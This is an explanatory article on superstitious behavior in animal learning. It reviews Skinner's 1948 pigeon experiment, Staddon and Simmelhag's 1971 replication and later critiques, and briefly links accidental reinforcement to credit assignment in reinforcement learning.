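# Superstitious behavior and accidental reinforcement in pigeons, people and learning algorithms

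## What does it mean to reinforce a response by accident?

In the psychology of learning, superstitious behavior is behavior that develops or persists as if it produced a reward, although the reward arrives whatever the learner does. The standard example is a hungry pigeon in a small cage. A hopper of grain swings within reach for a few seconds at fixed intervals, which the bird cannot change. B. F. Skinner reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that six of eight pigeons fed this way developed distinct routines.

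A pigeon in this position would get as much grain by standing still and eating whenever the hopper appeared as by turning in circles for the whole session. Standing still would also take less effort. The bird's routine therefore has to come from something other than its usefulness, either the way the bird learns or the way hungry pigeons behave around food. Skinner proposed that each delivery of food strengthened whatever response it happened to follow. Psychologists call this accidental reinforcement ("adventitious" in older papers) and have argued for decades about whether it is what happened in his cages.

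### Two kinds of conditioning

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behavior by something that follows it. Skinner gave the textbook demonstration in the American Scientist article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957). A pigeon faces a small translucent plate, the "key", and pecking it closes an electrical circuit that the experimenter has wired to a food tray. If the bird is hungry, one delivery of food right after a peck is enough to raise the rate of pecking. This change in behavior through its consequences is called operant conditioning. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, the rate falls to its original level or lower, and this decline is called extinction.

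Extinction can be very slow when food was already rare. Skinner's article describes a pigeon, from experiments by W. H. Morse and R. J. Herrnstein at Harvard, that had long been fed only once every 900 pecks. With the food tray disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. A response can therefore continue long after the rewards stop, which matters for any theory in which a few chance pairings with food have to sustain a habit through many intervals when food doesn't follow the response.

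In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns a relation between two events that don't depend on its behavior. A bell rings, food follows, and after some repetitions the dog salivates at the bell. The dog is responding to the bell as a sign of food, but salivating doesn't bring the food, because the experimenter controls both. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, a translation of a Dutch chapter from 1980, writes that Pavlov's interest began with his dog salivating when it saw and heard the man who brought the food.

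The wired key is plainly an operant procedure and the bell a Pavlovian one, but feeding a pigeon by the clock is harder to classify. Skinner could treat it as operant because, in his first sentence, he allowed "contingent on a response" to mean only that the reinforcement comes after the response. If order and closeness in time are enough, a clock can condition a bird as well as a switch can. But Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, pointed out that food at regular intervals is also a Pavlovian procedure, called temporal conditioning, in which the time since the last meal takes the place of the bell. Since both descriptions fit the same apparatus, the procedure alone cannot show which kind of learning is taking place.

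### What the bird must do for its food

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines when reward comes. Three schedules recur in this literature, and two have easily confused names, fixed-interval and fixed-time. Staddon and Frank tested pigeons on both in *Temporal control on periodic schedules*. On the fixed-interval schedule, the first peck after a set number of seconds brought grain. On the fixed-time schedule, grain came at regular intervals whether or not the pigeon pecked.

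| Schedule | What the bird must do for food | If it never responds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-interval, 12 seconds | Peck once after 12 seconds have passed since the last meal; earlier pecks have no effect | It never eats |
| Fixed-time, 12 seconds | Nothing | It eats every 12 seconds |
| Variable-time, averaging 8 seconds | Nothing | It eats at irregular moments, about every 8 seconds |

The table uses Staddon and Simmelhag's values. A loop of punched film controlled their irregular schedule, with gaps of 3 to 21 seconds between food deliveries. They called the two free schedules "response-independent" fixed-interval and variable-interval, so readers of the older papers have to check whether a "fixed-interval" bird had to peck for food.

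Fixed-interval and fixed-time schedules can look almost the same to an observer. A bird that pecks steadily on a 12-second fixed interval eats about every 12 seconds, just as it would if the food came regardless of pecking. Most of its pecks are unnecessary even though it must peck to be fed, so unnecessary pecking doesn't reliably show that the food would come without it. Skinner's 1957 records for a ten-minute fixed interval show the bird pecking faster and faster as the interval runs, though a single peck at the end would have earned the same grain.

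### Contiguity and contingency

Contiguity is closeness in time between a response and a reward. Contingency is the degree to which the response changes the chance of the reward. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025) states that a contingency implies a causal relation, while proximity implies only a temporal one. In an ordinary experiment with a wired key, the peck causes food to arrive at once. Contiguity and contingency are both present, so the experiment cannot show which of them taught the bird.

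Contiguity and contingency can each occur without the other. When a clock operates the hopper, food that happens to arrive just after a turn is contiguous with the turn but not contingent on it. The reverse is harder to arrange, but Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, describes an experiment in which a rat's lever press produced a reward only after a delay of 2 minutes, or 16 minutes in a second version. Each rat had a partner that received rewards at the same times whether or not it pressed. In most pairs, the rat whose press had produced the reward was already pressing more than its partner after the first reward.

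The usual measure of contingency is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response)

The first term is the probability of the outcome when the learner responds, and the second is its probability when the learner does not. As *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains, the value ranges from +1, where the outcome occurs if and only if the learner responds, to −1, where responding prevents an outcome that would otherwise have occurred. A value of zero, called a null contingency, means that responding does not change the probability of the outcome.

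A response and food can be paired many times even when the contingency between them is zero. In a hypothetical 20-minute session divided into 240 five-second slices, a clock delivers food to a pigeon in every third slice, 80 times in all. The pigeon turns in 180 of the slices, at moments unrelated to the clock.

| | Food | No food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| No turn | 20 | 40 | 60 |

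The probability of food is 60/180, or one third, when the bird turns and 20/60, also one third, when it doesn't, so the difference between them, ΔP, is zero. Yet 60 of the bird's 80 meals, or three quarters, have coincided with a turn.

Suppose those coincidences strengthen turning, so that in a later session the bird turns in 228 of the 240 slices. Food now coincides with a turn 76 times out of 80. There are more pairings, but ΔP hasn't changed, because the number of pairings depends mostly on how often the bird turns. Jenkins and Ward's *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* found that people make the same mistake, judging their control by the number of successes and ignoring the actual contingency. If the bird went on to turn in every slice, the bottom row of the table would be empty. The second half of the formula would then have no value, and the bird would have no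 evidence from its own experience that food comes without turning.

The example assumed that the turns fell at random with respect to the clock, but real pigeons can tell time. If a bird turned only in the third slice of each cycle, the table would show 80 turns that coincided with food, 160 slices with neither, and zeros elsewhere. ΔP would be 1, its maximum, even though the food would still have come if the bird had sat down. Whether a contingency is null depends on what the apparatus would have done at that same moment if the bird had done something else, and a tally of events can be misleading about this. Skinner conceded something close to this at the end of his paper, where he wrote that a clock set to 15 seconds in effect favors the responses that pigeons tend to make 15 seconds after eating.

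Gallistel has a different objection, which is that nothing in the cage marks off the slices. Cutting the same session into one-second slices lowers the probability of food per slice from one third to one fifteenth, because there are more slices but still only 80 meals. A ΔP of zero stays at zero, but any other value can change with the width of the slice. He prefers to compare rates, such as meals per minute, which need no slices. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, dealt with the problem by building the slices into the equipment. For 57 thirsty rats, he set one probability of water for each second with a lever press and another for each second without. Pressing fell when he made the two probabilities equal, even though, as Hammond stressed, a press was as likely to bring water as before. The decline was therefore due to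 the free water rather than ordinary extinction.

This counts against the idea that only closeness in time matters. It does not refute accidental reinforcement, because rats that learned under a real contingency and then lost it differ from a pigeon that never had one.

### Who gets the credit?

When the food hopper appears, the pigeon has just turned its head. It has also been standing near the wall, it last ate about 15 seconds ago, and it has been in the cage the whole time. Any of these could have brought the food. Working out which earlier actions or cues caused a reward is called the credit assignment problem, and a superstitious response looks like one wrong solution to it.

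Animals often solve the problem fairly well. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rescorla played the same two-minute tone to two groups of rats, with the tone on for about a tenth of the session. One group received electric shocks only during the tone, at a rate of about one every four minutes of tone. The other received shocks at the same rate throughout the session, whether or not the tone was on. Tone and shock were paired equally often in both groups, but only the first group came to fear the tone, while the second feared the chamber instead.

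Gallistel derives this result with a little algebra. Let *c* be the rate of shock credited to the chamber and *t* the extra rate credited to the tone. Both are present during the tone, so *c* + *t* must equal the rate observed then. The tone is on for a tenth of the session, so *c* + 0.1*t* must equal the overall rate. For the first group, the observed rates are 0.25 and 0.025 shocks a minute, which gives *t* = 0.25 and *c* = 0. For the second group, both rates are 0.25, which gives *t* = 0 and *c* = 0.25.

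Whether a rat does anything like algebra is a separate question. Eelen quotes Rescorla's unease at the thought of animals counting events over long stretches of time, and his hunch that they rely on simpler "tricks". A leading candidate is learning from surprise. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a learner that compares the reward *r* with *V*(*c*), the value it already expects from being in that place, and credits the response only with the difference, *r* − *V*(*c*). If a meal is worth 1 and the cage alone predicts nothing, a response that comes just before the meal gets the full 1. Once free meals have taught the bird to expect 0.8 from the cage alone, the same coincidence gives the response only 0.2. This requires no counting, and under certain conditions the end result matches ΔP. Gallistel rejects models of this family because, he argues, they must assume moments at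 which a reward "failed" to happen. If a model like this is right, though, a pigeon is most at risk of accidental reinforcement when it is new to the cage, because its first few free meals are the most surprising.

People face much the same problem. In the brain-imaging experiments in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, participants chose among shapes that drifted across a screen. The task was designed so that many choices could have caused a given reward, and so that participants' behavior caused only some of the rewards.

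Learning algorithms can also reinforce actions by accident. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses, to collect more. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and defines it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. With little data, a lucky outcome looks the same as an earned one. The survey illustrates the problem with a toy world in which the agent makes a series of two-way choices and only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. An algorithm that credited every step of a successful run equally would also strengthen the later choices, which had made no difference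 to the outcome.

Calling a pigeon fed on a timer "superstitious" describes how its behavior looks. Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if" its behavior caused the food, which doesn't establish that the bird has made that mistake or that accidental reinforcement produced the behavior. In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) compared three explanations, only the first of which requires an accident. The first is the chance pairing of response and food. The second is stimulus substitution, in which a signal for food comes to elicit the responses that food itself elicits, such as pecking. The third is that frequent food brings out the foraging behavior typical of the species.

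## What did Skinner see in 1948, and how did he explain it?

Skinner argued for accidental reinforcement in a five-page paper with a single graph. The American Psychological Association reprinted it in 1992 as a centennial feature. Much of the debate since 1948 has been about details the paper leaves out.

### Eight hungry pigeons

Skinner kept each pigeon hungry, at 75 percent of its well-fed weight, and put it in an experimental cage for a few minutes a day. In the main experiment, a clock presented a food hopper every 15 seconds, and a relay held it in place for five seconds.

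One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage, two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as though lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, sharply one way and more slowly back, sometimes taking a few steps. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements at the floor without touching it. The other two birds developed no clear habit.

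In the six clear cases, two observers could agree perfectly on how often the response occurred. Skinner had not seen any of these responses in noticeable strength while the birds were getting used to the cage, before regular feeding began. Once a response had formed, the bird typically repeated it five or six times in 15 seconds. Each bird, except the one that turned, almost always performed its response in the same part of the cage, usually facing some feature of it. Skinner concluded that the food had conditioned the birds to respond to something in their surroundings, not merely to repeat a series of movements.

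### The feedback loop

Skinner thought the cause was usually obvious. The bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, such as turning. The food strengthens turning, so the bird turns more often during the next interval. This makes the next delivery more likely to arrive just after a turn, and if it does, it strengthens turning again.

Extinction counteracts this reinforcement, because each turn without food weakens the response a little, and most turns go without food. If a bird turns five times in 15 seconds, at most one turn can come immediately before the hopper appears. Skinner acknowledged this, and also that food sometimes arrives just after the bird has done something else. He claimed only that the response gains more strength than it loses.

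The loop also needs a first coincidence strong enough to start it, and Skinner allowed that a single food delivery might be enough. In an excerpt from his later book *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he presents this as a drawback of fast learning, because a species that can change its behavior after one reward can also learn from a reward it did not produce.

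### Why short intervals should work better

Skinner expected faster and stronger conditioning when the food came more often, and he gave two reasons. One is that a pigeon's behavior becomes more varied the longer it has been since a meal. He asked the reader to imagine a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdraws. Most would show the bird near the hopper, facing the wall or turning to one side. A hundred taken at ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing many different things. If food comes back quickly, the bird will probably be doing much the same as last time, so successive meals strengthen the same response. He thought that at a very brief interval the bird would simply hold its head toward the opening where the food had been.

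The photographs were imaginary, and later observations suggest the opposite pattern. Staddon and Simmelhag recorded the order of their pigeons' activities between meals and found the most variation early in the interval and the least just before food. But those birds had been through weeks of daily sessions, and their behavior was much less regular in the first three, so Skinner may have been right about new birds but wrong about trained ones.

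His other reason was extinction, since a longer wait leaves time for more unrewarded responses, which cancel the effect of an occasional reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meal right after a turn adds 10 points to the strength of turning and that each unrewarded turn removes 1. A bird that turns five times in 15 seconds, the last time just before the food, gains 10 points and loses 4, so the turning grows stronger. If it turns at the same pace but has to wait a minute, it makes 20 turns, gains 10 points and loses 19, and the turning dies out.

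This agrees with Skinner's report that 15 seconds was a very effective interval at that level of hunger and one minute much less so. But he could also lengthen the interval once a response was established. One bird kept responding at a high rate, with no sign of weakening, when food came only every two minutes. In the invented numbers, each unrewarded response must by then have subtracted much less than a full point. This is plausible, because pigeons are slow to stop pecking when food has long been rare, but it means that the rule for starting a superstitious response differs from the rule for keeping it.

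### The bird that hopped

Skinner followed one bird much further than the rest. It received food once a minute for many hours, and its response changed form over that time. At first it moved its head sharply from the middle to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the bird turned its whole body and took a step or two. Eventually stepping became the main part of the response, and the bird hopped from its right foot to its left while still turning its head and body to the left.

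Hopping is easier to record than head turning. Skinner stood the pigeon on a tambour, a drum-like air chamber, connected to a smaller tambour that closed an electrical contact each time the bird took a step. He checked the recorder by watching the bird and listening to the clicks. The bird could also hear the clicks, but they were unrelated to the feeding.

The record showed that in each minute the bird did not hop for the first 10, 15 or even 20 seconds after eating, then hopped rapidly until the food came. Skinner pointed out that a pigeon produces the same curve when it has to make a response chosen by the experimenter to get periodic food. For this bird, at least, there is good evidence that it was making the superstitious response when the hopper appeared.

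Skinner then switched off the clock. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it slowed to few or no hops in a 10- or 15-minute stretch. After 20 minutes with almost no hops, he restarted the clock. The first meal increased the hopping slightly, the second increased it more, and the bird climbed smoothly back to its old rate. He extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the clock again. This time the bird began to walk about the cage, and the hop never came back.

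The switch to walking is the paper's best piece of evidence for accidental reinforcement. The same bird developed a different response in the same cage with the same clock, as one would expect if the response arose by chance.

The earlier return of the hop is harder to explain by the loop, in which food strengthens whatever behavior it follows. If the bird had hardly hopped for 20 minutes, the first meal probably did not follow a hop, yet hopping began to recover at once. It seems more likely that the food itself had become a cue for hopping, after many hours in which food and hopping had occurred together.

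Timberlake and Lucas later tried to repeat the result with four pigeons fed every 15 seconds. They withheld food for 12 sessions, until the birds stood motionless nearly all the time, and then resumed the timed feeding for eight days. All four quickly went back to stepping and bobbing along the wall that held the hopper. Timberlake and Lucas took this as evidence against Skinner's account, since chance should have produced a new response. But their birds went through extinction only once, and Skinner's bird had also returned to its old response after one extinction. The retest therefore doesn't quite test Skinner's result, which was itself a single change of response in one bird.

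### Cards, bowling balls and a concession

Skinner wrote that the experiment "might be said to demonstrate a sort of superstition", and he offered two human parallels. Card players perform rituals to change their luck, and he argued that a few accidental connections between a ritual and a good hand are enough to set up the habit and keep it going through many failures. Similarly, a bowler keeps twisting an arm and shoulder after letting go of the ball, as if to steer it.

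Skinner distinguished the bowler's twist from the card player's ritual. The twist is the right kind of movement for changing a ball's direction, and he thought it carried over from occasions when the bowler was touching a ball. It also keeps some relation to the ball's path, since the bowler is watching the ball and reacting to it. A card player's ritual usually has no such origin, so its form is arbitrary. Skinner grouped the pigeons with the card players because different pigeons had developed different responses.

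Skinner gave no data on people for either comparison. John Staddon later argued that Skinner's "as-if" description led readers from pigeons to people by inviting empathy with the bird. Skinner also applied his explanation to the many laboratory experiments in which a signal indicates that food is available and itself becomes rewarding. Pigeons in these experiments often turned, flapped their wings or pecked near where the signal appeared. Skinner attributed this behavior to chance coincidences with the signal and called the cause "unmistakable", but again gave no figures.

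Skinner conceded that the clock favors whatever pigeons tend to do 15 seconds after eating. This amounts to a loose contingency, which he thought would tighten once one of those responses had gained strength. If all pigeons did the same things in the same order after eating, however, the clock would favor the same responses in all of them, and the birds should end up alike. His account therefore works only if each bird is consistent from one interval to the next but different from the other birds. That is possible, but he reported no observations of the sequence in any bird before conditioning. He also left open whether pigeons have any unlearned behavior suited to producing a given effect on their surroundings, and said that this was under investigation.

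### How much could the experiment show?

Eight birds are enough to show that feeding by the clock can produce odd routines. Supporting Skinner's explanation requires more detailed data, because it depends on what each bird was doing when the hopper appeared, especially the first few times. Skinner described such coincidences between behavior and food in general terms, but he did not report seeing one start a response. The only timed record in the paper comes from the hopping bird, long after its response had formed.

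For the other birds, readers can't tell from Skinner's paper whether the response came just before food or just after it. Timberlake and Lucas found that circling usually came early in the interval, soon after a meal, while head bobbing was most frequent at the end, and they noted that Skinner had counted both as superstitious in the same sense. If his turning bird did most of its turning early, food seldom followed a turn closely and could have done little to reinforce turning. Staddon and Simmelhag also could not always tell which part of the interval Skinner was describing. In their experience, the activities after a meal can be the more striking ones early in training, with birds leaping and flapping, so an observer without a timed record might well notice those first.

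Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, adds that Skinner did not give the number of sessions or explain how he identified the responses. The two observers' perfect agreement shows only that people could count a response once someone had picked it out. Another observer might have picked out a different movement or noticed what the birds had in common. Timberlake and Lucas suspect that Skinner made most of his observations very early in training, when behavior may have looked more diverse, and that he looked for single movements that suited his theory. Both suggestions are guesses. Timberlake and Lucas had no strong evidence that the early diversity lasts for any length of time, and Skinner did not always stop early, since he spent many hours with the hopping bird.

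The experiment also had no comparison condition. Skinner could say that the responses were absent before the regular feeding and present afterward, so feeding by the clock had something to do with them. But frequent food might make a hungry pigeon turn or swing its head even if the food never closely followed either movement. Distinguishing this from accidental reinforcement would take a second group of birds, fed just as often but never right after the response in question. In an excerpt from *Upon Further Reflection* published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner later said that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, but testing more birds under the same procedure could not distinguish between the two explanations.

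### What the loop predicts

The account is definite enough for later experiments to count against it.

| Prediction | Why it follows | Skinner's evidence in 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds differ from one another | Chance decides which response the first meals follow | Five different responses in six birds |
| The response nearest to food gains strength and lasts | Food strengthens what comes just before it | A timed record of one bird |
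| The form of a response drifts | Food arrives after any variant, so nothing holds the original form in place | One bird, from a head movement to a hop |
| Short intervals work better | Fewer unrewarded responses occur between meals | 15 seconds against one minute, without figures |

Some of these predictions would be weak evidence for the loop even if they held. Birds could differ because they arrived with different habits, and a movement could change form through practice alone. The prediction about the response nearest to food would be harder to explain in other ways. According to Steele, whichever response comes closest to food in the early trials should become more frequent as the next delivery approaches. If food regularly follows one response and the bird then replaces it with another that food has rarely followed, chance pairing cannot explain the change.

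## What did pigeons do when their behavior was recorded second by second?

Staddon and Simmelhag saw a replacement of this kind in their 1971 experiment. They could trace it to a particular session because Simmelhag had scored what each bird did throughout the interval between meals.

Two sets of findings from the 1960s gave reason to doubt Skinner's explanation. On schedules that make an animal wait between rewards, pigeons often pace or turn in circles early in the wait. Food never comes at that point, so it can hardly be strengthening those movements. Pigeons will also start to peck a key that simply lights up for a few seconds before each meal, and Williams and Williams found in 1969 that the pecking continues even when each peck turns off the light and cancels the meal. Skinner's birds could have been doing either or both of these things.

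### Six pigeons and sixteen behaviors

Staddon and Simmelhag kept six pigeons at 80 percent of their well-fed weight. Four received free food on both the 12-second fixed-time and the 8-second variable-time schedules, two starting with the fixed schedule and two with the variable one. Two of these, birds 31 and 47, later moved to the 12-second fixed-interval schedule, on which they had to peck a lit key for food. Birds 40 and 91 were trained only on the fixed-interval schedule. Each meal was two seconds at the grain hopper, and each daily session ended after 64 meals. Every bird spent at least 26 sessions on each of its schedules.

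Before the feeding began, Simmelhag watched the birds in the chamber and drew up a list of behaviors, which she revised as new ones appeared. The final list had 16 entries, including facing the hopper wall, pecking that wall, pecking the floor, flapping, preening and putting the head in the hopper opening. She recorded them with push buttons, pressing once for each peck or quarter turn and holding the button down for as long as a continuous behavior, such as preening, lasted. From these records she and Staddon could calculate how likely each behavior was in each second after a meal.

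### One bird's twelve seconds

Bird 49 had never been in an experiment before and began on the fixed-time schedule. Once its behavior had settled, it typically spent the first few seconds after a meal turning in quarter circles. Between six and eight seconds after the food, it began to peck the wall that held the hopper and continued until the hopper came back. It alternated the pecking with rapid side-to-side head shakes, which none of the other birds did.

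Staddon and Simmelhag called the pecking the terminal response, the behavior that dominates the end of the interval and continues until food arrives. They called the turning an interim activity, one of the behaviors that fill the early and middle part of the interval, when food is unlikely.

All four free-fed birds came to peck the hopper wall as their terminal response on the fixed-time schedule, and three did so on the variable-time schedule. The fourth, Bird 29, still waited with its head in the hopper opening at the end of its variable-time sessions and first pecked the wall in its twelfth session on the fixed-time schedule. Interim activities differed more from bird to bird and included pecking the floor, flapping, side-stepping along the hopper wall and wandering about with the beak against the ceiling.

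Skinner took the differences between his birds as a sign that chance had determined their responses. These birds fit that explanation poorly, because food seldom followed the behaviors that differed most between them. The behavior that food regularly followed was much the same in all of them, varying mainly in where on the wall the bird pecked.

By the end of training, each bird's behavior during the intervals had become very regular. Two to five sequences accounted for most of the last 192 intervals on each free schedule. A bird might skip an activity, but it never performed one out of order. In the first three sessions, 19 different sequences had made up a similar share of the intervals for Bird 31, and 25 for Bird 29.

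Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds were responding mainly to the time since their last meal. They rejected the idea that each activity triggered the next because an activity that began late in the interval was shorter than one that began early, and the next activity followed sooner.

### Does it matter whether the peck is required?

The most direct comparison comes from Bird 47, whose pattern of behavior hardly changed when it went straight from free food every 12 seconds to food it had to earn by pecking a key. Many of its pecks at the key were too light to work the switch, although Simmelhag could see them. Bird 31 kept its old wall pecking and added key pecking after it, at the end of the interval. If a few accidental pairings can shape a pigeon's behavior, a real requirement to peck ought to shape it much more.

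Both birds could have carried over habits from the free schedules. Birds 40 and 91 could not have, because they had never been on those schedules, yet their interim activities looked much like those of the free-fed birds. An activity that appears in the same part of the interval whether or not the food is free probably doesn't depend on the bird mistaking free food for earned food.

The requirement also didn't make the birds peck faster. The switch usually registered fewer key pecks than Simmelhag had counted on the wall when the food was free, partly because it missed the light ones. But the free-fed birds spread their pecks over the wall, so any key-sized patch would have received fewer pecks than the key did when pecking was required. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that a requirement may mostly determine where a pigeon pecks and have less effect on the form or frequency of its pecking.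 This might reconcile their result with that of the psychologist R. J. Herrnstein, who had found in 1966 that pigeons pecked a key less when food came free every 11 seconds than when they had to peck for it. In a count of key pecks, a bird that had shifted its pecks to another part of the wall would have appeared to be pecking less.

### The response that should have won

Before Bird 49 began pecking the wall, it spent seven sessions doing little except keeping its head in the hopper opening. Steele reports that its head was there more than 90 percent of the time in the last two seconds before food. That is a sensible place for a hungry pigeon to wait, and by Skinner's rule this response should have prevailed over the others. The seven sessions included 448 meals, so food must have arrived about 400 times while the bird's head was already in the opening.

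In the eighth session the bird pecked the wall instead, for the first time, and it kept doing so for the rest of its training. The other free-fed birds also started pecking the wall, though at very different times. The last column of the table shows the number of earlier sessions multiplied by 64 meals.

| Bird | Earlier experiments | Free schedules, in order | First peck at the hopper wall | Free meals before that session |
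|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Yes | Fixed-time (26 sessions), variable-time (111) | First fixed-time session | 0 |
| 29 | Yes | Variable-time (26), fixed-time (109) | Twelfth fixed-time session | 2,368 |
| 47 | No | Variable-time (36), fixed-time (36) | Twenty-eighth variable-time session | 1,728 |
| 49 | No | Fixed-time (37), variable-time (36) | Eighth fixed-time session | 448 |

Three of the four birds at first put their heads in the opening more than they did anything else, then switched to pecking. (Steele attributes this switch to all six pigeons, but Staddon and Simmelhag report it only for these three.) Pecking was close to full strength as soon as it appeared, and no bird later replaced it with a different terminal response.

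A chance pairing of a peck with food might have triggered the change to pecking, but it could not explain why all three birds that switched did so in the same direction. Skinner thought a single pairing might be enough, and totals for whole sessions don't show what happened around the first few pecks. But if Bird 49 happened to peck the wall just before a meal in its eighth session, food would have strengthened pecking once, compared with some 400 times for putting its head in the opening. For pecking to replace that response, it must have had some advantage that the other lacked, and the same must have been true in the other two birds.

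Staddon and Simmelhag also questioned Skinner's inference about the speed of learning. He had written that superstition would be unlikely if it always took three reinforcements to change a response. They pointed out that this is true only if a response normally disappears unless food follows it at once. If a pigeon will repeat a movement 20 times without reward, food can follow the movement by chance several times before the pigeon stops, so even a slow learner could become superstitious. Superstitious behavior is therefore weak evidence that pigeons learn from a single reward.

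### A gap in the feeding times

On the variable-time schedule, food always came at least three seconds after the previous meal. The birds began their terminal response after about two seconds and generally continued until food arrived.

There was one revealing exception. The film loop that controlled the schedule held 31 intervals. The longest was 21 seconds, the next longest was 13, and there was nothing in between. Once a bird had waited more than 13 seconds, it therefore had no chance of food until the twenty-first. At about 14 or 15 seconds, Bird 47 pecked less and briefly went back to turning in quarter circles. A second bird showed a slight dip without the turning. (Staddon and Simmelhag name it as Bird 31 in their results and as Bird 29 in their discussion.)

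They took this as a sign that the terminal response follows the probability of food from moment to moment, and that interim activities return when that probability falls. Catania and Reynolds had reported a similar relation in 1968 for pigeons that had to peck for their food. The dip is weak evidence, though, because the 21-second interval came up only once in every 31, or about six times per bird in the three sessions that went into the averages. The dip also does little to separate the two theories. Food never followed a peck during the gap, so Skinner could have expected pecking to weaken there too.

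### Variation and selection

Staddon and Simmelhag based their own explanation on an analogy with natural selection, which removes less successful variants from a population but doesn't create them. They proposed that one set of principles generates an animal's behavior in a situation and that reinforcement then eliminates whatever is less closely related to reward. They called the first set principles of behavioral variation, and included in it what the animal has learned in similar places, its tendency to explore, the responses typical of its species and stimulus substitution.

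On this view, reward only removes competing behaviors and does not strengthen the one that survives. Staddon kept the idea in a later textbook chapter, *Reward and Punishment*, where he illustrates it with a remark attributed to Michelangelo about making a statue by removing the marble that didn't belong to it. The chapter still treats closeness in time as very important, but not sufficient to explain operant behavior.

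If reinforcement only selects among behaviors, free food cannot explain a lasting habit, because no behavior earns more food than any other. Staddon and Simmelhag compared the idea of accidental reinforcement to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for color, then attributing their whiteness to "accidental selection", when they are white because the first mice were white. They argued that what a pigeon does when given free food similarly reflects the kind of animal it is and what it has already learned.

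They accepted that chance might fool a bird for a while, since a few meals are too small a sample to distinguish a real connection from a coincidence. But they thought the mistake was much less likely to last, because animals are generally good at separating the effects of their own movements from other events. This ability is why the world doesn't seem to spin when we turn our heads.

The same scheme suggests another explanation for Skinner's hopping bird. When reward stops, selection weakens and behavior should become more varied. A bird that has gone through extinction twice might then start walking even if food never happened to follow walking.

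This argument's comparison with mice works only if reinforcement does nothing except select, which is the point in dispute. As Staddon and Simmelhag admitted, we observe only that one behavior comes to predominate, which could happen because reward strengthens that behavior or because it weakens the others.

Their scheme also does not easily explain their own best result, the switch to pecking. In the first seven sessions, nothing Bird 49 did was more closely connected with food than putting its head in the opening, so a process that eliminates less connected behaviors should have kept that one. The switch therefore has to come from the principles of variation, and they could only suggest what those might be. Pecking might be especially susceptible to stimulus substitution, or something in the past experience of most pigeons might favor it. They acknowledged that a theorist who could invent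 such principles at will could explain "everything—and nothing".

### Why pecking?

Staddon and Simmelhag's leading candidate for an explanation was stimulus substitution, in which a signal for food comes to produce the same behavior as food itself. Food makes a pigeon peck, and on a fixed-time schedule the time since the last meal could serve as the signal. This would explain why the pecking comes late in the interval and why several birds developed it independently, without requiring that food ever followed a peck. They thought stimulus substitution described most of their cases but could not be a complete explanation.

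One reason was Bird 29, which kept its head in the opening through all 26 sessions of the variable schedule. Pecking displaced this response only in the twelfth session after the schedule changed. Staddon and Simmelhag called such a response metastable, meaning it lasts while conditions stay the same but does not come back after a disturbance. Stimulus substitution can explain where the response came from, since food also draws a pigeon's head into the opening, but not why it lasted so much longer in this bird than in Bird 49. Skinner and others had also seen behaviors other than pecking persist for long periods under free food.

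A second difficulty came from experiments with other rewards. In 1969 Howard Rachlin got pigeons to peck a lit key when the reward was a reduction in electric shock. It isn't clear that shock makes pigeons peck, so there may have been no natural response to transfer to the signal.

The birds always aimed their pecks at the hopper wall, and a theory modeled on a dog's salivation does not explain why a response would be aimed anywhere. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this was a bigger problem for the standard account of Pavlovian conditioning than for stimulus substitution used simply as a description of what the birds did.

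The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland had reported a case that fits the principle even less well. They rewarded a chicken with food for standing on a platform for 15 seconds, and it began to scratch vigorously while it stood there. Chickens scratch the ground when looking for food, but the movement does not resemble eating.

To cover such cases, Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the best available signal for food puts the animal into a food-related state. Its behavior then depends on its species, its history and its surroundings. Stimulus substitution is the special case in which the animal does to something in its surroundings what it would do to food. This may explain why pecking took so long to appear. Pigeons usually start pecking a key within a hundred pairings when it lights up before each meal, but the free-fed birds had no lit key to peck because cardboard covered the keys.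 Staddon and Simmelhag explained the interim activities similarly, suggesting that other motives become prominent when food is unlikely, as may happen in rats that drink excessively between meals.

### What Skinner may have been watching

Four free-fed birds are a small sample, and Simmelhag did all the scoring herself. Timberlake and Lucas instead trained several observers and found that pairs of them agreed more than 90 percent of the time on the main categories. Scoring errors probably don't threaten the central 1971 result, because a pigeon with its head in the hopper opening is hard to confuse with one pecking the wall. Such errors matter more for finer distinctions, such as whether a bird is side-stepping along the wall or moving its head along it.

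The small sample is a bigger problem for the claim that pigeons in general end up pecking than for the case against Skinner. Timberlake and Lucas cite later studies that extended the findings to longer intervals, to water as the reward and to rats, but the birds in their own first experiment never pecked the hopper wall. Even one pigeon that abandons a response after about 400 close pairings with food is a serious problem for Skinner's claim that such pairings are enough to maintain it.

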